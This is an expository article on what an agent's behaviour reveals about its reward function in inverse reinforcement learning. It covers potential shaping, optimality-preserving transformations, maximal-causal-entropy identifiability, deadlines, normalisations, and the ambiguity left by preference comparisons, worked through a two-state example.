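# What behaviour can reveal about a reward function: identifiability results in inverse reinforcement learning

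## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what optimal behaviour reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each step a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) restates it as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

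Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers have used it for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these uses have different requirements. A wrong reward function is good enough for copying a demonstrator if it produces good copies, but not for learning what a person prefers. Preferences are hard to infer because different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this "degeneracy" and already treated it as a key issue.

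### The inverse problem and its behavioural models

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment with finitely many states and actions. In state s the agent picks an action a. The dynamics τ(s,a) give the probability of each next state s', and the agent receives the reward R(s,a,s'). A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Some papers use a reward that depends only on the state, R(s), or on the state and action, R(s,a), and this choice changes what behaviour can reveal about the reward.

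A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and it stands for the agent's behaviour. The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onward under π. Its companion, the Q-function, is the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')]

The expectation runs over next states s' drawn from τ(s,a). V⋆ and Q⋆ denote the same quantities for the best possible policy. An action is optimal in s if it maximises Q⋆(s,a), and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. This is stricter than earning the highest possible return from the starting point. Skalse and Abate note that a policy can do that and still choose badly in states it never reaches.

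The observer sees π, usually knows τ and γ, and wants R. To get from one to the other the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy. Most of the literature uses one of three. The simplest is that the policy is optimal. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

π(a|s) = exp(Q⋆(s,a)/λ) / Σ_a' exp(Q⋆(s,a')/λ)

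Here λ > 0 is the temperature (many papers write β = 1/λ). At a high temperature the agent chooses almost uniformly, and as λ falls towards zero its choices concentrate on the optimal actions. The maximal-causal-entropy (MCE) model instead builds randomness into the objective. Its policy maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t (R(s_t,a_t,s_t+1) + λH(π(s_t)))]

where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how random the choice in a state is. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with Q⋆ replaced by a "soft" Q-function that satisfies

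Q_λ(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γλ log Σ_a' exp(Q_λ(s',a')/λ)]

A Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, whereas an MCE agent allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would lose more time than the faster route saves. Real agents may fit none of these models, but an identifiability theorem assumes a model and establishes what behaviour under that model leaves undetermined about the reward.

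Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make that question precise by treating a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The policy determines R up to a set of transformations (or R is "identified up to" that set) when two rewards produce the same policy if and only if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. The set then contains exactly the changes to R that leave the policy unchanged.

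This kind of ambiguity is separate from the error that comes from small samples. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study that error when the observer knows the policy but has to estimate the dynamics from recorded trajectories. With n states and k actions, they show that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find, with high probability, a reward under which the observed policy is optimal. The bound assumes that some reward makes the policy better than every alternative by a fixed margin, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that margin. The method is guaranteed to find a compatible reward but not necessarily the true one, and more samples don't shrink the set of compatible rewards. The results that follow all assume unlimited data, so collecting more data can't remove any ambiguity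 they leave.

### Potential shaping

One source of ambiguity affects every environment and all three behavioural models. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Over a trajectory s_0, s_1, …, s_n the extra terms add up to

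Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_t+1) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

The sum telescopes because the term γ^(t+1) Φ(s_t+1) added at step t is subtracted at step t+1, leaving only the first and last terms. As n grows, the last term, γ^n Φ(s_n), goes to zero because γ < 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of an endless trajectory by −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value from s drops by Φ(s), and so does the value of every action in s, so the ranking of actions and the optimal policies don't change.

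*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. It also proves the converse that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any transformation other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant may make the resulting policy suboptimal for the original reward. This converse concerns transformations that must preserve optimal policies under any dynamics. But in inverse reinforcement learning, when an observer watches an agent in only one environment, the dynamics are fixed, and many more changes to the reward leave optimal behaviour unchanged.

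### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out the compatible rewards for one fixed environment, an optimal policy and a reward that depends only on the state. Their result takes a few lines to derive. In each state, give the label a1 to whichever action the policy takes, so that the policy always takes a1. Let P_a be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of the next states after action a in s, and write R and V as vectors with one entry per state. The value of the policy satisfies V = R + γP_a1 V, so

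V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

The inverse exists because γ < 1. The policy is optimal exactly when no one-step deviation improves on it, which means that R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V in every entry, for every other action a. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so R cancels from both sides. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives the condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

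Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives long-run values, and P_a1 − P_a is the difference between the two actions' transition probabilities. Choi and Kim prove the version for rewards that also depend on the action, where the immediate rewards no longer cancel and their difference appears as an extra term.

The condition is a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action, with zero on the right-hand side. R = 0 satisfies all of them for any policy, as does any other constant reward, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. (Komanduru and Honorio allow for a case in which no nonzero reward is compatible with the policy, but that case can't arise, because nonzero constants are always compatible.) If some R satisfies the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of R, and so does R plus any constant.

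A very small world shows what is left. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Both actions always work, and γ = 0.5. The agent moves when it is in A and stays when it is in B. From B it collects R(B) forever, so V(B) = R(B)/(1 − 0.5) = 2R(B). From A it collects R(A) once and then goes to B, so V(A) = R(A) + 0.5 × 2R(B) = R(A) + R(B). In both states the policy's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so both inequalities say that V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0. Substituting the values gives

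R(B) ≥ R(A)

An observer can learn only that the reward is higher in B than in A. Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B fit the behaviour, and so do 9 and 10, or −500 and 3. The behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the rewards or any constant offset added to both. Adding an offset is a case of potential shaping, because setting Φ to the same number k in both states adds (γ − 1)k = −k/2 to every reward.

Ng and Russell wanted an algorithm that returns one answer, so they added criteria for choosing among the compatible rewards. Their linear programme looks for the R that maximises

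Σ_s min_a [(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R](s) − c‖R‖₁

subject to the condition above and an upper bound R_max on the size of each reward. The minimum runs over the actions other than a1. The first part favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. In the second part, ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rewards and c is an adjustable weight. The intuition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, is that a useful reward should separate the observed policy clearly from its rivals and should be simple, with few nonzero entries.

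In the A/B world, the programme maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − c(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). Set R_max to 1. If c is below 2, the solution is −1 for A and +1 for B. If c is above 2, it is the degenerate solution, zero for both. The agent behaves identically in both cases, and only c, which the analyst picks, has changed. The criterion selects a reward without adding evidence about the agent. Ng and Russell described their criteria as heuristics, and Komanduru and Honorio say the criteria were chosen to make the solution unique.

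Other rules select different rewards. Choi and Kim add up the margins over all alternative actions instead of taking the smallest, because the original version can fail when there are several optimal policies. Komanduru and Honorio minimise ‖R‖₁ while keeping every margin at 1 or more. In the A/B world, their rule leaves a tie between rewards of 0 and 1, rewards of −1 and 0, and every pair in between.

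### The exact answer for general rewards

Once the reward may depend on the action and the next state as well, even the ordering of A and B goes. Skalse and colleagues give the exact statement. Suppose an optimal policy gives positive probability to every optimal action in every state. Then it determines R up to optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R' is such a transformation of R if there is some function Ψ, assigning a number to each state, for which

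E[R'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R.

Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward, R'. Every state has at least one optimal action under R, so the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions is Ψ(s). This is the Bellman optimality equation for R', which defines optimal value and has only one solution. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under R', and by construction they are the same as under R. Conversely, if R' has the same optimal actions as R, its optimal value function serves as Ψ.

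Read as a recipe, the definition shows how much freedom there is. Pick any number at all for the value of each state. Give each optimal action the expected reward Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')], which makes the books balance. Give every other action anything less than that. Potential shaping changes Ψ and leaves alone the gaps between optimal and rejected actions. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant stretches all the gaps by the same factor. A general optimality-preserving transformation can set each gap separately, at a thousandth or a million, because an agent that never takes a bad action shows nothing about how bad it is. (An agent that randomises does show it, in how often it takes the action.)

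Here are two rewards for the A/B world that produce the same optimal behaviour.

| Action | Reward R | Reward R' |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 4 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 |
| Move from B | 1 | −4 |

R is the state-only reward from before, with 0 in A and 1 in B. R' comes from choosing Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(B) = 2. Under R', moving from A is worth 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10 and staying there is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so the agent moves. In B, staying is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and moving is worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, so it stays. But both actions in A give more immediate reward under R' than either action in B. The conclusion that B is the better place to be came partly from the behaviour and partly from the assumption that reward depends only on the state. Skalse and colleagues warn that this assumption may or may not be warranted. A designer writing down a task can restrict the form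 of the reward without losing much, but an observer who does the same is making an assumption about someone else's unknown reward.

If each state has a single optimal action, the observer learns only inequalities on the expected rewards, so the compatible rewards fill a region with as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Each tie between optimal actions adds an equation, which reduces the region's dimension by one.

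More recent work describes the same freedom in other terms. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) writes the compatible rewards in terms of a free vector V that equals the optimal value function, as Ψ does above. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the "feasible reward set", which contains all the rewards for which the demonstrator is optimal, and requires the entries of each reward to be non-negative and sum to one. These constraints fix the scale and rule out R = 0, but they still allow the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

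The exact theorem avoids R = 0 differently, by assuming that the agent uses every optimal action. Under R = 0 all actions are optimal, so such an agent would sometimes take each of them. If it always moves from A, staying there must be worse. In the A/B world this turns R(B) ≥ R(A) into R(B) > R(A). Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption may be demanding. Without it, an unused action might be just as good as the one the agent took, the zero reward fits every policy again, and transformations no longer give a simple description of the compatible rewards. They also argue that a wrong assumption does little harm if the learned reward is only used to compute a policy, because an observer who mistakes an unused optimal action for a bad one will miss some good options but won't recommend a bad one.

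A further assumption is that the reward affects the policy only by determining which actions are optimal. Without this assumption, an agent with two equally good actions could in principle encode its whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of picking one of them.

### States the agent never visits

So far the observer has known the policy in every state. Someone who watches an optimal agent, even forever, learns the policy only in the states the agent visits. Skalse and colleagues show that this enlarges the set of compatible rewards. The inequality with Ψ must hold as before, with equality in visited states for exactly the actions the agent takes. In unvisited states, the set of optimal actions can be any non-empty set.

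This leaves the rewards in unvisited states almost entirely unconstrained. The one restriction is that if an unvisited state is very valuable, the actions that lead there from visited states must have rewards low enough to explain why the agent doesn't take them. Suppose the agent in the A/B world starts in B and stays there, with a reward of 1 per step, so V(B) = 2. A reward of 100 per step for staying in A fits the observed behaviour as long as the reward for moving from B to A is less than −98. If that reward is −99, moving to A is worth −99 + 0.5 × 200 = 1, which is less than the 2 the agent gets by staying in B. If moving out of A gives no reward, an agent with this reward function would stay in A forever if it started there, while an agent with the original reward function would leave at once. If rewards depended only on the state, the observer in this example would lose no information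 by never seeing the agent in A, because an agent that preferred A would have moved there from B.

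## What randomised behaviour reveals, and when it fixes the reward

If an agent takes every action with positive probability, and some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other, it eventually visits every state and reveals its whole policy to an observer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a single long recording of such an agent is enough to estimate both π and τ.

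The action frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. Let V_λ(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ) be the value function of a maximal-causal-entropy (MCE) agent. Its policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s))/λ)

For two actions a and b in the same state, V_λ(s) cancels:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q_λ(s,a) − Q_λ(s,b)

Suppose the agent in the A/B world has λ = 1 and takes its preferred action (moving from A, staying in B) 80% of the time. In A, it moves four times as often as it stays, so the long-run value of moving is log 4 ≈ 1.386 higher than that of staying. The agent may like moving for its own sake, or it may want to be in B, and the frequency alone doesn't show which.

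### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit an MCE policy. Taking logs in the formula for the policy, and writing Q_λ as immediate reward plus discounted future value, gives

λ log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γE[V_λ(s')] − V_λ(s)

So the policy and the value function together determine the reward. Their theorem adds that the policy places no limit on the value function. For any function v of the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with v as its value function:

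R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s)

To check this, suppose the future value is v. The value of action a is then R(s,a) + γE[v(s')] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for V_λ gives v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. Since that equation has only one solution when γ < 1, v is the value function.

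With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown entries. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state, and changing them amounts to potential shaping. If the observer doesn't know λ, they can't determine the scale of the reward either, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

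Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves the same freedom in the reward. The formula becomes R(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)) − γE[v(s')] + v(s), where v is the optimal value function.

In the A/B world, setting v = 0 gives a reward of log 0.8 = −0.223 for the preferred action in each state and log 0.2 = −1.609 for the other. An agent with this "action reward" prefers certain actions regardless of where they lead. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2.773 instead gives a reward of −1.609 for both actions in A (for moving, −0.223 − 0.5 × 2.773 + 0 = −1.609) and 1.163 for both actions in B. An agent with this "state reward" cares only about being in B.

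Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. If the reward attaches to the action rather than to its result, an agent with the action reward still chooses "move" in A 80% of the time. An agent with the state reward chooses it only 20% of the time, because "stay" now takes it to B.

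The action reward is a special case of R = λ log π, which fits any MCE policy in any environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an analyst can get this reward by training an ordinary classifier to predict the agent's actions and taking the logarithm of its output. A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore not evidence that a method has found the agent's goals.

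Economists knew about this ambiguity much earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, an agent always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a random shock that only the agent sees. The choices therefore look random to an observer, and if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as an MCE policy. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce identical behaviour when the shocks are suitably scaled. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that two rewards give the same choices only if they differ by a potential.

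The models still explain the randomness differently. The economic model doesn't need to assume that people value randomness in their own choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it unclear why they would.

### A second environment

Watching the same agent after the swap would settle the matter in the A/B world. Write d for v(B) − v(A). Solving the swapped world for any reward in the family gives

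log(π("stay"|A)/π("move"|A)) = d − 1.386

The action reward has d = 0 and the state reward has d = 2.773, which gives the two predictions above. An even split between the actions would mean d = 1.386, a mixture of both motives. Each frequency the observer might see corresponds to exactly one value of d. The only remaining ambiguity is that the same number could be added to both v(A) and v(B), which would add a constant to every reward.

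Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two MCE agents, or one agent observed twice, with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for R, with its own unknown value function. Setting the formulas equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if

w(s) − γE_τ[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃E_τ̃[w̃(s')] for every s and a

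holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. (The tilde marks the second environment.) The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some reward fits both.

The original and swapped A/B worlds meet this condition. Subtracting the equations for the two actions in A gives w(B) − w(A) = −(w̃(B) − w̃(A)). Subtracting the "stay" equation in A from the one in B gives w(B) − w(A) = 3(w̃(B) − w̃(A)). Both equations can hold only if w(B) − w(A) and w̃(B) − w̃(A) are zero.

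Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can also identify the reward, without any change in the dynamics. An agent with a lower discount factor gives future rewards less weight, so comparing the two policies separates immediate reward from future value. In the A/B world, any second discount factor works. This method fails where actions don't affect the next state, because the agent can't influence its future and so acts the same at every discount factor.

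Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated MDP with 10 states and 5 actions, using exact policies, which ruled out sampling error. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their algorithm reproduced the behaviour closely from six different starting points but didn't find the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

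These two discount factors are far apart, which helps because solving for d in the A/B world means dividing by their difference. If they were 0.5 and 0.51, small errors in the estimated log-frequencies would grow by a factor of around a hundred. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the linear equations need to be well conditioned as well as solvable.

A second environment adds evidence, since the agent could have behaved in many ways there. That evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that the reward and λ stayed the same, and the observer also has to know both discount factors. Rawat and Rust call such experiments a luxury. An economist who wants to predict the effect of a new tax often has data from only one tax regime.

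### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also remove the ambiguity. The reward then cancels when the observer compares two actions in the same state, leaving

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b])

Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some v solves these equations for every state and pair of actions. In the A/B world, both states give 1.386 = 0.5d, so d = 2.773 and the state reward is determined up to a constant. This agent's behaviour reveals that the difference in reward is 2.773, whereas an optimal agent's behaviour revealed only that B has the higher reward.

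The equations can also have no solution. If the agent stayed in B 90% of the time but still moved from A 80% of the time, the equation for B would give d = 4.394, while the equation for A would give d = 2.773. Behaviour can therefore refute the state-only assumption but can't confirm it, because the action reward fits the 80% policy just as well.

When a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant if and only if there is no non-constant function of the states whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for every action. If the dynamics are deterministic, we can check this by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. In the A/B world, the agent can reach both states in one step from A, so the condition holds.

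A board fails the test if every action moves a piece to a square of the opposite colour. No square leads to both colours, so no link joins black squares to white ones. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward on every black square and subtracting 2 on every white square does not change behaviour, because the total extra reward depends only on the starting colour. From a black square, the extra rewards are 1, then 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and so on, cancelling in pairs to give 0. From a white square, they add up to −2.

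Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) used a similar condition to argue that their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, recovers state-only rewards. Cao and colleagues found that this condition, as stated, was unclear about the role of actions. In a world with one action that can lead anywhere, chains of links connect all the states, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. For random dynamics, Cao and colleagues therefore also require each state to have as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Kang adds that the algorithm's guarantee depends on training reaching its exact theoretical endpoint.

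### A known deadline

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in many deterministic environments, one MCE agent's behaviour fixes the reward for every state and action up to a single constant. This seems to contradict the result that leaves one free number per state. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and its reward function doesn't change over time.

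They define two levels of identifiability. A model is weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of each state-action pair, up to one constant. Weak identifiability always holds when the dynamics are deterministic and there is a single starting state. In their version of the MCE model, which doesn't discount the entropy bonus, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so we can recover the totals from the log-probabilities, up to that constant.

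To recover individual rewards from the totals, we solve a system of linear equations, one for each trajectory, so the trajectories must be varied enough. Kim and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs, with an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every node can be reached from every other, the model is strongly identifiable at a long enough horizon exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. An existing algorithm checks this in time proportional to the number of arrows. One action that leaves the agent where it is makes the graph aperiodic, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to let the mice stay put.

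The deadline explains the difference between the two results. Over T steps, potential shaping adds γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) to the total reward. The first term vanishes on an infinite horizon, but with a deadline it remains, so shaping changes which end states the agent prefers unless Φ has the same value in every state where the agent could end up. In an aperiodic world with enough steps, the agent could end up in any state, so Φ must be constant. On the black-and-white board, the number of steps fixes the final colour, so Φ can differ between colours.

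In the A/B world, an observer can tell the action reward from the state reward if the agent has a deadline and gets no reward for the state it ends in. An agent with the action reward takes its preferred action 80% of the time at every step. An agent with the state reward does the same until the last step, when it chooses at random because its final action doesn't affect any reward.

A deadline isn't enough to fix the reward if the reward may change over time, because the potential can then change too and reach zero at the end. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Behaviour then fixes the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the agent never visits. Kim and colleagues can therefore use the agent's changing behaviour as time runs out as extra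 evidence about the reward only because they assume the reward is constant.

Random dynamics can also prevent behaviour from revealing the reward. Kim and colleagues describe a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state gives 10 more reward than the rest. The agent can't influence its path, so it chooses uniformly, as it would if all rewards were equal, and even weak identifiability fails. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics under the same requirement on the number of independent actions as before. This requirement is demanding, since a state with 50 possible successors needs 50 independent actions.

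### Normalisations and priors

An analyst with data from one environment and no deadline can still get a single answer by adding conditions on the reward. Economists often use an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they treat as known. This supplies one equation per state, which is exactly what the policy leaves open. If the anchor action a_s has reward zero, the value function must satisfy

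v(s) = γE[v(s')|s,a_s] − λ log π(a_s|s)

This has a single solution, which determines the rest of the reward. In the A/B world with "stay" as the anchor, v(A) = 3.219 and v(B) = 0.446. The reward for moving is then 2.773 in A and −2.773 in B.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated reward may lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. Both points are correct, and the A/B world shows why the second matters. Every row of this table fits the original behaviour exactly.

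| Rule for choosing the reward | "Stay" in A | "Move" in A | "Stay" in B | "Move" in B | Chance of "move" in A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 80% |
| Reward depends only on the state | −1.609 | −1.609 | 1.163 | 1.163 | 20% |
| "Stay" has reward zero | 0 | 2.773 | 0 | −2.773 | 98% |
| Smallest sum of absolute rewards | −0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 | 61% |

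The last row minimises Ng and Russell's penalty, which analysts often use to favour sparse rewards (those with few nonzero entries). Counting nonzero entries doesn't single out one reward here, because six compatible rewards have two and none has fewer. A preference for sparsity may reflect a reasonable belief about what goals look like, but the agent's behaviour doesn't support any row over another.

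Another common restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when their rewards differ only by potential shaping, apart from places the agent never visits. With few features, there may be no two such sets, and behaviour then fixes the weights. The choice of features is still an assumption, and if they leave out something the agent cares about, the weights can be unique but misleading.

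A normalisation adds evidence when its numbers come from outside the behavioural data. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor action is replacement, whose cost an analyst could look up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows a more general normalisation that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. If a separate dataset records how well people in each state fared under the same policy, its averages can supply those numbers. A hospital's outcome records could do this for a model of its doctors' decisions, as long as those outcomes measure what the doctors were trying to achieve.

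## Which losses matter for using a learned reward

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. The four normalisations of the 80% policy gave four different rewards for the A/B world. Any of them works for choosing actions in that world, because under all four the best policy is to move from A and stay in B. But their best policies can differ in other worlds, such as the one where the two actions swap effects.

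### Sources and uses

Skalse and colleagues make this precise by describing data sources and uses of a reward in the same way. A data source is a function f that takes a reward and returns everything an observer could learn from unlimited data, such as a policy or a list of choice frequencies. Two rewards R1 and R2 belong to the same group when f(R1) = f(R2). The observer can find the group that contains the true reward but can't tell which reward in the group is the true one.

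A use is a function g that takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants to compute, such as the set of optimal policies. It also sorts rewards into groups, and any reward from the right group is good enough. These groups describe the ambiguity tolerance of the use. The ambiguity of the source is harmless when each of its groups lies inside a single group of the use:

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

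Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g. When f and g are both data sources, the relation means that f is no more ambiguous than g. The order is partial because each source may reveal something that the other does not.

If g depends on the reward only through f, then f ≤ g. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through Q⋆, so any change to the reward that preserves Q⋆ also preserves the policy. No algorithm given only the policy can recover information about the reward that is missing from Q⋆.

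What Q-functions lose is how the reward depends on the next state. Rearranging the definition of Q^π gives

E[R(s,a,s')] = Q^π(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')]

so Q^π fixes the expected reward of each state and action, and nothing more. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 1/2. It could give a reward of 1 in both cases, or 3 in one and −1 in the other, and the Q-function would be the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S'-redistribution. It can alter rewards across possible next states as long as their expected value stays the same, and it can set the reward of an impossible transition to anything.

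Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't include this freedom because it concerns rewards of the form R(s,a). With n states and k actions, R(s,a,s') has n²k entries, but an MCE policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. In the A/B world, the policy provides two numbers, and the reward has eight unknown entries.

### What each source leaves open

The table gives the main results. A trajectory is an endless path from one of the agent's possible starting states. A fragment is a finite piece of a path that can begin in any state and can have zero steps. Φ is the potential in potential shaping.

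| Source | What stays undetermined | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function (Q^π, Q⋆ or soft) | S'-redistribution | Fixes the expected reward of each state and action |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | S'-redistribution and potential shaping | Leaves one more free number per state |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Shows only which actions are best |
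| Exact returns of trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Fixes the total, but not when the reward arrives |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Fixes the differences between totals |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Fixes the reward of everything that can happen |
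| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least: shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, positive scaling, rewards of unreachable transitions | Shows only the order of the totals |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions, and at least positive scaling; at most, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Depends on the environment |
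| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, positive scaling, rewards of unreachable transitions | Fixes the totals up to scale and a constant |

The rows on returns follow from the telescoping sum. Shaping lowers the return of a trajectory by Φ(s_0), so a potential that is zero at every start state leaves exact returns unchanged. Comparisons depend only on differences between returns, so a potential that has the same value at every start state leaves them unchanged.

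In the noisy rows, a labeller sees two paths with discounted returns G1 and G2 and prefers the second with probability

exp(G2/λ) / (exp(G1/λ) + exp(G2/λ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes are more likely when the returns are close. Comparisons of fragments are so informative under this model because they include comparisons with the empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the labeller prefers a single transition to the empty fragment with probability p, the transition's reward is λ log(p/(1 − p)). With λ = 1 and p = 73%, that is about 1. The result therefore depends on asking a person whether one step is better than nothing at all, which is an awkward question.

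### Why noise can help

A labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much two rewards differ. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with reward x and a gamble that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and gets no reward afterwards. For any x between 0 and 1, a perfect labeller ranks 1 above x and x above 0. But the agent should take the safe action only if x is more than 0.5, and the ranking doesn't show whether it is. A noisy labeller with λ = 1 prefers x to 0 about 57% of the time if x is 0.3, and about 67% of the time if x is 0.7.

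Noise-free choices between lotteries determine utilities up to scale and an added constant, a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern. For example, a labeller can compare a certain outcome of utility x with a gamble that gives utility 1 with probability q and utility 0 otherwise, and is indifferent when q = x.

The same example shows why the theorem on noiseless comparisons of trajectories gives only a bound. Changing x from 0.3 to 0.7 preserves the order of the outcomes, but it is neither shaping nor scaling. Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem allows for such additional changes, and they leave the exact set of order-preserving changes as an open problem.

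The advantage of noise depends on its exact form. If a labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however much better one option is, the answer frequencies reveal only how the options rank. Skalse and colleagues stress this dependence, and also that their result requires unlimited data, with many judgements of every pair.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that both conditions fail for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. In the paper's example, people would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time whether the worse one has an obvious spelling error or contains dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat the two flaws as equally serious. In the paper's experiments, the model also poorly predicted the strength of preference that labellers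 reported directly.

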